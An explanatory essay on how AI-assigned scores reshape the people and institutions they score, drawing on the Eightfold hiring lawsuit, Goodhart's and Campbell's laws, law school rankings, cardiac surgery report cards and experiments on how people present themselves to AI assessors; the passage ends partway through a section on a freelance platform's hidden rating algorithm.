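# How scores assigned by AI systems change the people and institutions they score

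## What a score is and how scoring can change the scored

An AI score is a number or grade that a model assigns to a person or organisation and that someone uses to make a decision about them. Lenders use scores to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, employers to decide which applications to read, and delivery platforms to decide which courier gets the next job. Unlike most things that are measured, people and organisations can respond to their scores. They may rewrite an application, learn a skill, or live with the consequences of a low score, and any of these can change the facts on which the next score is based. Sociologists have studied this process in school rankings and economists in credit markets, and computer scientists have more recently developed a mathematical theory of it.

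### One application, followed round the loop

In December 2025 Erin Kistler, a product manager with a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience, applied online for two senior product jobs at PayPal. The application form's web address contained the name of Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software. Kistler did not get an interview. Kistler and a second applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, then sued Eightfold in a proposed class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*. They filed in a California state court, but an April note from the law firm Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), lists the case in federal court. The plaintiffs' account of how their own applications were handled is an allegation. But their complaint also quotes extensively from Eightfold's technical and marketing writing, which gives an unusually full picture of how one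 vendor builds a score.

Eightfold's software first uses a language model to turn the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A machine learning engineer at a payments company and a data scientist at an insurer can therefore get similar numbers, even though their job titles share no words. The software then computes some quantities that are easier to interpret: how far the candidate's skills overlap with the required ones, whether their past job titles lead towards this post, how much they resemble people who have done the job well, and "hireability", an estimate of whether someone like them would join a company like this one. A final model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions with known outcomes, combines all of this into one prediction. The result is a score from 0 to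 5, in half-point steps.

The two sides give different accounts of the decision that follows the score. According to the complaint, employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before any human has looked at them. Eightfold describes the score as a property of a candidate and a job together, not of the candidate alone, and maintains that the model "does not replace human decision making". These accounts can be reconciled, because a recruiter can make every decision personally and still never scroll down far enough to see the candidate who scored 1.5.

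An applicant who hears nothing will usually try something else next time, perhaps a new job title or a skills section that borrows its wording from the advertisement. Later applicants pick up the same advice and start with a résumé already altered in this way. The employer's choices also become data. Eightfold advertises a platform that learns from "every talent decision", so candidates whom recruiters interviewed after seeing their scores may become positive examples for the next model. Candidates whose applications nobody opened may become negative examples, or leave no record of how they would have done. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works on predictions that influence what they predict, gives the equivalent case from banking, where a bank that lends on a model's advice will later have repayment records only for the loans it approved. Fitting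 the model again on data of this kind is called retraining, and it allows earlier scores to influence later ones.

Two organisations share the role of scorer in Kistler's case. Eightfold, the vendor, built the score, and PayPal, the user, had jobs to fill. Their stated goal is to find people who will do a job well; Eightfold's phrase is "likelihood of success". A model can learn from success on the job only if somebody has recorded it. Otherwise it needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. In the marketing material that the plaintiffs quote, the training outcomes are things like who was interviewed, offered a job or hired, all of which happen before the first day of work. The comparison with high-performing employees does add some information about performance, but a model fitted to offers primarily learns what recruiters have liked. The training data cannot show whether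 the people recruiters like turn out well.

### Where organisations use AI scores

Hiring is only one setting where AI systems score people. Credit is the oldest, since lenders scored borrowers statistically long before they began using machine learning. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms combine customer ratings with records of accepted and cancelled jobs, and the resulting score can affect a worker's access to further work. In education, software grades essays and flags students who seem likely to drop out. Some public agencies use risk scores to choose which benefit claims to investigate.

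SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% of respondents said their organisation uses AI in recruiting. (The main text gives the sample as 1,908 people, the note on method as 1,722.) That figure is too high as a measure of scoring, since it also covers software that schedules interviews or places job advertisements. The share of applications that go to employers using AI in recruiting may be higher than 27%, because large employers receive far more applications each and are more likely to use AI somewhere in human resources. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% do so, against 33% of those with fewer than 100.

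In the same survey, 56% of respondents said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. The rest most often measured productivity, cost savings, better decisions and employee satisfaction. An employer that tracks the hours its recruiters save can be satisfied with a score while the quality of its hires stays the same or falls.

### Reactivity, performativity and drift

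Reactivity is change in behaviour caused by being measured, evaluated or observed. The term comes from research methods, where reactivity is a nuisance because people who know they are in a study act differently. *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article on media rankings of American law schools, made it the object of study. In a later interview, published as *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland thought that the original account had underplayed how far numbers help to produce the object they measure. "Hireability" is a fair example. Candidates have always varied in how likely they are to take a job, but a low likelihood could not lose them an interview until someone computed it and recruiters could sort by it.

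Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. It overlaps with reactivity, but either can occur without the other. An applicant who rewords a CV has reacted to the score, but may be no better or worse at the job. If a bank charges a borrower a higher rate because of a poor score, the extra cost may lead the borrower to default without ever learning that the score existed. The difference matters especially for hidden scores. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that many applicants have never heard of Eightfold. If so, secrecy limits reactivity, because people can hardly tailor themselves to a model they do not know about, but it does not reduce performativity of the kind the borrower experiences.

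Drift is a widening gap between what a scoring system pushes those it scores towards and the scorer's stated goal. Suppose a hiring score rewards a smooth sequence of job titles, and over five years applicants learn to choose jobs for their titles while employers still want competence. The system is drifting, even if the model accurately predicts who will get an offer.

Statisticians use the word "drift" differently, which causes confusion. In machine learning, "concept drift" or "distribution drift" usually means any change over time in the process that generates the data. "Distribution shift" is another common name for it and avoids the clash. Fybish and Susnjak divide such changes by their cause and by what changes. Some changes come from outside, as when a hospital's patients grow older on average, and others come from the use of the model itself. In some cases only the mix of cases changes,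 as when a triage system alters who turns up at the hospital and when, but the link between a given symptom and the outcome stays the same. In others, that link changes too. If a high-risk flag leads to treatment that works, the features that used to precede a bad outcome no longer do.

Any of these shifts can occur without drift away from a goal. A recession raises defaults and makes a credit model less accurate, even if the score hasn't changed anyone's behavior. Drift can also occur with almost no visible shift, if people score well by giving up something the scorer never recorded. Many companies monitor their incoming data for statistical change, which is useful for detecting shifts but can miss drift.

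### Goodhart, Campbell and Merton

Three older ideas cover much of this subject, and writers on AI often conflate them. The first is Goodhart's law, which originally held that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart wrote this while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, in a paper on British monetary policy that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975 (Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* gives the full wording). The term is now used more broadly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to cases in which someone pursues a metric so hard that further optimisation stops helping or does damage. In this version, the metric may have been useful at first, and some optimisation for it may have done good.

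Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The psychologist Donald Campbell stated it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. The distortion of the process is what the law adds to Goodhart's. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to disadvantaged children's gains on a test ended up teaching the answers to particular test items. This destroyed the test's value as a measure and took teaching time away from the children. In another of Campbell's cases, which comes close to modern hiring software, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed. The staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those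 who most needed help.

Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and thought that some heavily used indicators, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. The law is therefore better read as a tendency whose strength depends on who can influence the number and what they stand to gain.

The third idea is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He added that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof that he was right all along. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition by requiring that at least some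 of those involved fail to see how their own belief helped to bring about the outcome.

Merton's definition does not fit AI scores exactly, because a score is usually a probability and is seldom plainly false at the start. A score is self-fulfilling in a weaker sense when it helps to cause the outcome it predicts. Biggs's condition fits rather well, but the mistaken belief is held by the analyst who validates the model, since the model has no beliefs. The analyst finds that borrowers with poor scores defaulted more often, as predicted, and concludes that the score was accurate. But the repayment records do not show how many of those borrowers would have paid at the lower rate.

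### Four ways a population can change

A low match score for a data-analysis job can lead to four kinds of change in an applicant. First, the applicant may change their self-presentation by putting quantitative projects at the top and leaving out volunteering, on the assumption that numbers raise the score. The new application may be entirely true, and it may not help, since people often guess wrongly about what raises a score. Second, the applicant may game the score, which means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure, for example by listing a programming language they cannot use. Third, the applicant may really improve by learning the language. Fourth, the applicant may change without doing anything. The employer rejects the application, the months out of work add up, and the gap in the CV, perhaps along with rusty skills, makes the next low score more accurate.

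The same new line in a résumé's skills section can come from a course or a lie, and the score rises by the same amount either way. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the scoring system, such as a work sample or a trial in which the employer hires a few low scorers anyway and sees how they do.

Scores are often meant to change behaviour, so not every change is damage. Lenders have good reason to want borrowers to pay on time to protect their credit ratings. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up with those at highest risk and keep them well. If this works, the predicted readmissions do not happen, and the model looks wrong because it helped prevent them. (Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy" but set the idea aside.) Fybish and Susnjak compare this with a model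 that estimates a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient then dies, and the model looks right. Judged by accuracy alone, the mortality model would rank above the readmission model, even though the readmission model helped keep people out of hospital.

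## What public rankings did to law schools and hospitals

The best evidence on how organisations respond to a score comes from American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990. Nearly all the schools appear on one list that applicants read, and the magazine has changed its formula several times, so researchers can see how schools respond. For *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder conducted 136 interviews, mostly with law school administrators and faculty, visited seven schools and analysed admissions data. They also compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank.

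### How a small difference in rank grows

Two law schools that are equally good for practical purposes could rank 28th and 34th, because a very small difference in scores can produce that gap. According to *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009), a tenth of a point on a single criterion can change a school's overall rank or tier.

Applicants then react to the gap. The legal writer David Lat recalls in Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) that about 30 years ago he chose Yale because it was the highest-ranked school that had admitted him. Most applicants probably give rank less weight, but Sauder and Lancaster found in admissions data, reported in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), that a school's rank affected how many people applied and how strong they were. The school in 28th place can therefore choose from a better pool. Its entering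 class then has a higher median score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and that median counts toward the next ranking.

Rankings affect money in a similar way, since universities use them to divide budgets between their schools and to decide which administrators to reward or fire. They also affect the opinions that feed into later rankings. *U.S. News* asks deans, professors, lawyers and judges to rate the schools, but nobody knows nearly 200 law schools well, and a rater with only a vague impression of a school may well remember its rank. Reputation ratings made up 40% of the overall score in 2014, according to *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* (Kaidesoja, 2022), and they probably reflected, in part, the previous year's ranking.

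The original difference between the schools ranked 28th and 34th was mostly noise, but the schools become more different because people act as though it were real. Espeland and Sauder call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The link through admissions has the best statistical support, but the strength of the whole feedback loop is harder to determine. Yale ranked first, alone or in a tie, from 1990 to 2025. A strong feedback loop would produce that record, but so would being the best law school in the country, and the rankings alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

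### Commensuration

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning unlike qualities into amounts on one scale. *U.S. News* picks a set of indicators and expresses each as a distance from the average school. It multiplies each distance by a weight, adds them up and rescales the total so that the top school gets 100. Roughly, for a school *i*,

score(*i*) = *w*₁*z*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*z*₂(*i*) + … , where *z* = (school's value − average value) / standard deviation.

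The weights determine how many points of bar passage (the share of graduates who pass the licensing exam) make up for a poor showing in the reputation survey. In 2014, reputation counted for 40% of the score, selectivity in admissions for 25%, success in placing graduates for 20% and faculty resources for 15%. The formula did not include the quality of teaching. A school that trained local students to practice in one town could get no credit for this, and it was now scored against Harvard on a scale it had not chosen.

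Kaidesoja goes further and argues that there was no agreed "quality of law schools" for the formula to measure, so the ranking set a norm that schools then moved towards. The choice of weights is certainly arbitrary. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built an online "Ranking Game" to show this. Users set their own weights for criteria that include having a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres.

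Some critics of *U.S. News* still want rankings. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, argues that people need some way to compare more than 190 scattered schools, and that citation counts would be more valid and reliable than opinion surveys. That is a fair answer to the complaint about bad data, but it doesn't address the complaint about commensuration. A citation ranking also puts every school on one scale, and the local school would probably do no better on it.

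### Money, work and gaming

Spending was the most visible change inside the schools. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures mailed only to people at other schools, who might fill in the reputation survey. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder they would rather have spent the money on teaching programmes or lower tuition but did not dare to stop. Most also admitted that they rarely read what other schools sent them, and one dean put it all straight into the recycling.

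Schools also moved scholarship money away from students who needed it and towards students with high LSAT scores. The entering class really does have higher scores, so this is not gaming in the strict sense. But the school teaches no better than before, and poorer applicants get less aid.

Career-services staff also described spending much more time tracking down every graduate's job status and less time counselling students and talking to employers. Some reported a conflict of interest when a student had one mediocre offer and hoped for a better one, because if the student waited, the school might have to report an unemployed graduate when the statistics were due.

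Schools also gamed the rankings outright. Some encouraged or required professors to take leave in spring, because the ranking used the autumn student-faculty ratio. Others moved students with low test scores into part-time or night programmes, where those scores did not count towards selectivity. One undergraduate college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who give.

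Cases like these could be exceptions, but a change in the *U.S. News* formula provides stronger evidence. Many law schools used to pay for temporary jobs for their graduates, and *U.S. News* gave those jobs full credit as employment until 2015, when it began to discount them. The College of William & Mary, which employed 22.1% of its graduates, fell five places to 29th, as ABA Journal's *Yale remains No. 1 in US News law school rankings* reported at the time. In the first full year of reporting after the change, the number of full-time, long-term, school-funded jobs that required bar passage fell by 52%, according to Above the Law's *Law Schools and the Cynicism of Disappearing Jobs* (2016).

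An improving job market might explain some of that fall, but it could hardly explain the loss of half the jobs in a single year. It is less clear what the students lost. One writer at Above the Law, a legal news site, had called the jobs "shenanigans", while another thought they were defensible when a school ran them well. Some of the jobs just padded schools' employment figures, while others gave graduates a real start in public-interest law, and the discount applied to both.

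### Why the schools could not shield themselves

The standard account among sociologists of organisations was that institutions cope with outside demands by complying on paper and carrying on as before, a tactic known as decoupling. A hospital might write a policy to satisfy an inspector without changing what happens on its wards. Sauder and Espeland (2009) argued in *The Discipline of Rankings* that law schools could not respond to rankings this way.

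Part of the reason is that the audience never goes away. An inspector leaves, but applicants, alumni, employers and trustees all see the rank, and a school that stands still will fall if its rivals improve their numbers. The rest of the argument concerns what happens inside. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault's work on surveillance, Sauder and Espeland held that staff come to judge themselves by the ranking. They feel pride or shame at a move of a few places even when they think the method is poor. One dean said that almost every decision now began with the question "How will this affect our ranking?" Once the dean, the admissions office and the students all think in these terms, no protected core remains. (This is also one route to institutional isomorphism, in which organisations in a field grow alike.)

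Rankings may put less pressure on schools when there are more rankers. About half a dozen prominent publications rank business schools, and they disagree, so a fall in one list matters less and a school can build its reputation around the list that suits it best. Luca and Smith, in *Strategic Disclosure*, collected the rankings that 240 American business schools displayed on their websites and treated the choice of what to show as strategic. Espeland and Sauder concluded that business schools have more autonomy than law schools and, with some embarrassment, recommended more rankings for law schools.

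The comparison is suggestive, but business and law schools differ in other ways. Having several rankings also does not remove the temptation to cheat. In 2021 a federal jury in Philadelphia convicted Moshe Porat, a former dean of Temple University's business school, of fraud over false data that the school had sent to *U.S. News*. The school's online MBA had held first place in the *U.S. News* ranking for several years.

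### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Heather Gerken, the dean of Yale Law School, announced that the school would stop giving *U.S. News* its data. She called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and argued that they penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and need-based aid. More than 60 schools followed, including 12 of the top 14 (Lat, *The New U.S. News Rankings*).

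*U.S. News* kept ranking law schools despite the boycott. In January 2023 it wrote to the deans of the 188 schools on its list and promised changes, according to Above the Law's *With Law Schools Dropping Like Flies From Its Ranking* (2023). It would give less weight to reputation surveys and drop spending per student, which favoured rich schools. Graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships would count the same as other employed graduates, a partial reversal of the 2015 discount. The magazine postponed action on complaints about need-based aid, loan forgiveness and diversity, according to 2Civility's *US News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. It also moved to data it could get without the schools' help, chiefly the figures that schools must report to the American Bar Association.

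*U.S. News* changed its formula in response to the boycott but kept ranking law schools. According to FindLaw, 157 of almost 200 schools responded when *U.S. News* asked them to confirm or correct their data for the 2026 edition.

The new formula bases 58% of a school's score on graduates' outcomes: 33% on employment ten months after graduation, 18% on first-time bar passage, and 7% on eventual bar passage. Applicants arguably care more about these outcomes than about a dean's opinion of a distant rival. But schools differ less on these measures than their ranks suggest. In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone and Yale fell to second, tied with Chicago. Among 2024 graduates, 98.4% of Stanford's 199 and 96.2% of Yale's 215 had full-time, long-term jobs or were in further study. About five more Yale graduates in jobs or study would have closed that gap.

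Law schools' ranks can change sharply from year to year because so many schools have similar scores. Tobin (2024) pointed out in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* that at least two schools had risen 28 places in a single year and one had fallen 37, though their teaching had probably hardly changed. Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor who forecasts the rankings, says in TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to #5 in the 2026-27 U.S. News* (2026) that very slight errors in his employment figures, or in rounding, can reorder the schools in his projections. *U.S. News* began averaging two years of employment and bar results in 2024, which should reduce the swings, but Muller still called the rankings "increasingly volatile" in 2026.

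Schools certainly have a reason to react to the new formula as they did to the old, but it is unclear whether they have. Muller said that a school that failed to double its career office was committing "academic malpractice", a remark that TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Don’t Double The Size Of Their Career Development Departments* (2024) put in its headline. A few months earlier, he had written on his own blog, Excess of Democracy (2023), that he did not know even anecdotally whether schools were hiring more career staff.

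Texas A&M's law school shows how hard it is to explain a single school's rise. *Texas A&M Law's rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown* (Deese, 2026) reports that the school climbed from 46th to 22nd in four years while it expanded its campus and attracted faculty and donors. In March 2026, TaxProf Blog (2026) projected that it would rank first in the country on the employment measure, at 100%. The school may have become better at placing its graduates, it may understand the ranking formula very well, or its rising rank may have attracted donors who paid for the next rise, and all three may well be true.

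### Report cards for heart surgery

Unlike law schools, heart surgery has an agreed measure of success, patient survival, to check rankings against. New York State began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations by hospital in 1990, and soon afterwards by surgeon. Pennsylvania followed within a few years.

A raw death rate would punish anyone who operates on very ill patients, so New York adjusts for risk. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from age, heart function and other recorded conditions. The sum of these chances is the number of deaths to expect, and

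adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the state's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Surgery was improving everywhere, so comparisons with other states are more informative. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson et al., 1998) found that deaths within 30 days among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found a comparable fall in Massachusetts, which published no report cards at the time.

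At least some hospitals improved because of the figures. St Peter's Hospital in Albany traced its excess deaths to emergency patients. It changed how staff stabilised them before surgery, and the death rate in that group fell from about a quarter to zero the next year, though one hospital's single good year is partly luck. Surgeons also seem to have cared about their standing for its own sake. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, estimated that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the profit at stake.

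Surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die. Risk adjustment should remove this temptation, but only if the model accounts for everything the surgeon knows about a patient's risk. Suppose a surgeon has had two deaths in 100 operations and the model predicted two, so the surgeon's adjusted rate equals the state average of 2.5%. The model puts the next patient's risk of death at 10%, but the surgeon sees frailty that the form does not record and puts it at 30%. If the patient survives, the adjusted rate falls to about 2.4%. If the patient dies, it rises to about 3.6%. Weighted by the model's 10% risk, these outcomes average exactly 2.5%, but at the surgeon's 30% they average about 2.7%. Refusing is therefore better for the surgeon's score, even if the operation is the patient's best hope.

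*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Medicare patients. Data on surgery patients alone would leave out those whom surgeons had refused, so the study also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group doctors could not select. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after the report cards. Bypass operations increased, but the extra ones went to healthier patients. Hospitals spent more, and heart attack patients did worse overall, with most of the harm falling on the sickest. The study concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

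Doctors' own accounts are consistent with this. In *The Influence of Public Reporting of Outcome Data on Medical Decision Making by Physicians*, Narins and colleagues (2005) surveyed New York's interventional cardiologists, who open blocked arteries with a catheter and for whom the state publishes similar figures. Of the 120 who replied, 79% agreed that publication had in some instances influenced whether they treated a particular patient, and 83% thought that patients who might benefit from the procedure could go without it because of publication. The survey doesn't show how often this happened. Doctors who disliked the report cards also had a reason to blame them, though most respondents were admitting to something unflattering.

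These findings are compatible. Surgeons can get better at operating while also becoming choosier about whom they operate on, and both changes lower the published death rate. Only the records of all heart attack patients show whether the system helped the people it was meant to help. Those records suggest that it did harm in the early years, though the evidence covers only two states and a few years. New York seems to have taken the concern seriously. In 2006 it began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, from the published figures for catheter procedures. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore et al., 2016) found that doctors then used these procedures on more of these patients, though still on fewer than in the comparison states.

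### From yearly rankings to AI scores

Rankings and report cards are public, appear about once a year and mostly concern organisations or established professionals. An AI score is often private, can change at any time and usually concerns one person, who may not know it exists. Only some of the findings about rankings depend on these differences.

AI scores should magnify small differences in almost the same way as public rankings. This takes only a sorted list and a reader with limited time, and a recruiter working down from the top of a candidate list is in much the same position as David Lat with his magazine. The effects may not compound, however. A law school's rank reaches applicants, donors and survey raters at once, and each group's reaction affects the next ranking. A private hiring score acts mainly through the employer that bought it, unless other employers use the same vendor.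 Whether low scores cause the outcomes they predict has to be tested directly, as economists have done with credit.

People scored by AI systems are also likely to avoid hard cases when they can choose which cases they take. A call-centre worker rated by software on resolved calls can pass the hopeless ones to a colleague, and a courier may be able to decline an order to a building with no lift. The heart surgery evidence suggests that they will do so whenever the model underestimates a case's difficulty and the score matters to them. This doesn't apply to job applicants, who have no cases to refuse.

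Findings about gaming are harder to apply to AI scores, because law schools knew which numbers counted and employed people to work on them. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Disclosing Less Due To Gaming* reports that Robert Morse, the magazine's chief data strategist, told law school staff that it had begun to disclose less about its method because some schools had tried to game it. Schools could still see that LSAT scores and graduates' jobs mattered. An applicant scored by a language model may not know even that much and will have to guess. The applicant also has no yearly date to prepare for, as law schools had with the autumn count of professors. Experiments, rather than interviews with deans, are needed to find out what people do when they can only guess at the criteria.

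The claim that people internalise rankings also needs new evidence for AI scores. Law school deans knew that all their peers could see their school's ranking. Drivers who check their customer rating every evening might internalise it in much the same way, perhaps more strongly because it is about them personally, but job applicants who never see their score can hardly take pride in it.

The improvement in surgery may be the finding that applies least to AI scoring. St Peter's improved because it could compare its deaths with an expected number and identify the patients who accounted for the difference. A rejected applicant typically gets no such information. A scorer that wants people to improve would have to tell them something they can act on, and the report cards give no reason to expect improvement without that.

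Law schools could also fight back together. They had well-known deans and a professional association, and the magazine needed to write about them, but they won only a new ranking formula. Job applicants don't know one another and need the job, so a boycott is nearly impossible, and Kistler and Bhaumik sued instead.

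## How people behave when they know an AI is judging them

Job applicants who learn that an AI will assess them usually have to guess what it will reward. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) examined what people guess and how they act on it. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, they found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them than when they expect a human to. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

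### Playing up the analytical side

In the first controlled experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers told about half of them that an AI would assess them and the rest that a person would, without saying what the task was. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI gave higher analytical ratings (an average of 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person) and lower intuitive ratings (4.20, compared with 4.82).

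Each gap is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions in psychology. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one facing the AI would give the more analytical answers roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The groups' beliefs about their assessor differed much more than their answers did. When asked how far the assessor would favour analytical traits over intuitive ones, they averaged 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a gap of 1.2 standard deviations.

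The effect was smaller, 0.30 standard deviations, in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans. Knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it and daily use made no clear difference. The effect was stronger among younger people, but the researchers tested more than a dozen traits, so this result could easily be due to chance.

People adjust their answers for human assessors too. In another experiment, participants described how they approach tasks, and their analytical ratings averaged 5.42 when assessment wasn't mentioned, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. At least four days later, they described themselves again, some of them for the other kind of assessor. Those who switched described themselves differently to each, averaging 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

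Goergen and his co-authors then imagined an employer that accepts anyone who averages above 6. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. This illustrative figure probably overstates the effect in real hiring. A cutoff of 6 is close to the average, so a small shift moves many people across it, and some would have crossed it anyway because people rarely answer exactly the same way twice. Applicants competing for a real job also usually face the same assessor, so their ranking would change only if some adjusted their answers more than others. If everyone's answers rose equally, an employer choosing the top ten would still choose the same ten.

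### Changing the belief

People can call themselves logical without giving anything up, so the researchers also made them choose between attributes. They invited 1,789 people to apply for a real research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 for an even mix and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to judge the ranking and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places, and it did not depend on what participants thought the position required.

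Three more experiments, each with more than 2,300 people, repeated the ranking task and added a third group that read something extra about the assessment. These are the median totals, where a lower number means a more analytical self-portrait:

| What the third group read | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your expectations about the algorithm could be wrong; write down why | 20 | 18 | 20 |
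| It is a misjudgment that algorithms cannot process emotion and intuition; write down why | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| An AI assesses the first stages, and a human makes the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

Questioning the belief removed the effect, and contradicting it reversed the effect. The reversal is weaker evidence, because asking people to explain why an algorithm might value intuition comes close to telling them what to put first. The text that only questioned the belief never mentioned intuition, but it had a larger effect than a change in belief alone would explain. In a separate test, it moved the belief only about halfway to the level for human assessors, yet in the main experiment people who read it ranked their attributes much as they would have for a human.

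Many employers now tell applicants that a human makes the final decision, as in the third experiment. Human involvement weakened the effect there but did not remove it, so Eightfold's assurance that its software does not replace human decisions would probably not stop applicants from writing for the software.

The evidence from real job-seekers is weaker. The researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing platform Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7). Applicants for the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41 and those for the human-assessed job averaged 4.02, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers alternated their invitations between the jobs in batches but could not guarantee random assignment, and freelancers who dislike AI assessment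 may have declined to apply. All these studies measured how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they work.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) examines the work people produce when they expect an AI to grade it. In November 2024, the researchers paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 everyday pictures, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 of the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Both groups knew the criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate), and a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Because a fixed share of captions won, workers had no reason to try less hard for a grader they thought lenient.

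Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones than the other group (an average of 251 characters versus 229) in less time (85 seconds versus 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20.1% versus 10.4%).

OpenAI's GPT-4o and three graduate students each marked every caption for quality out of 9. GPT-4o gave captions written for ChatGPT an average of 6.05 and those written for a human 6.32. The students gave them 5.07 and 4.97 respectively. The students' scores rose by about one point for every 100 characters, so the captions written for ChatGPT, which were 22 characters longer, should have scored about 0.2 points higher, but they scored only 0.1 higher. At equal length, both GPT-4o and the students gave higher scores to the captions written for a human, by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation depending on the measure.

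Comparing captions of equal length can be slightly misleading here, because the choice of grader also changed caption length. A 250-character caption was ordinary in the ChatGPT group but fairly long in the other group, where it may have come from a more diligent writer. GPT-4o's lower average marks do not have this problem and are better evidence that workers took less care. But an employer that cared only about what human readers liked would have lost nothing overall by announcing an AI grader. It would also have saved money, since GPT-4o graded everything for $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the students cost $6,480.

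The doubling of pasting depends on rather few people. Twenty-six workers who pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds produced about three-quarters of all the pasted captions. If chance had put a few more of them in one group, the result would have changed considerably. Still, the result fits with *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment in which workers followed an AI's recommendations 14% less often when a human-resources specialist could see them doing so. People seem to expect a human, but not a machine, to think less of them for using AI.

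A similar concern for human opinion might explain the extra care. Workers with a human grader said a high score would make them happier, apart from the money, than workers graded by ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 5). In an exploratory analysis, Goergen and his co-authors found that people also said they put in less effort under AI assessment. But people don't always feel less judged by a machine. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites research in which people found mental health screening chatbots more judgmental than human professionals.

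GPT-4o is now several generations old. If the experiment were repeated today, both groups might paste more, because newer models write better captions and more people use them at work.

### Hidden rules on a freelance platform

Workers in the caption experiment knew the three criteria, but the skilled freelancers Rahman (2021) studied in *The Invisible Cage* used a platform that hid its criteria. Rahman drew on more than three years of interviews, archives and observation as a registered user. The platform's earlier ratings had been easy to understand and easy to game. Clients scored each project, and larger projects counted for more, according to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. Nearly everyone had close to five stars, which made the ratings useless for choosing between freelancers, so the platform introduced a secret algorithm.

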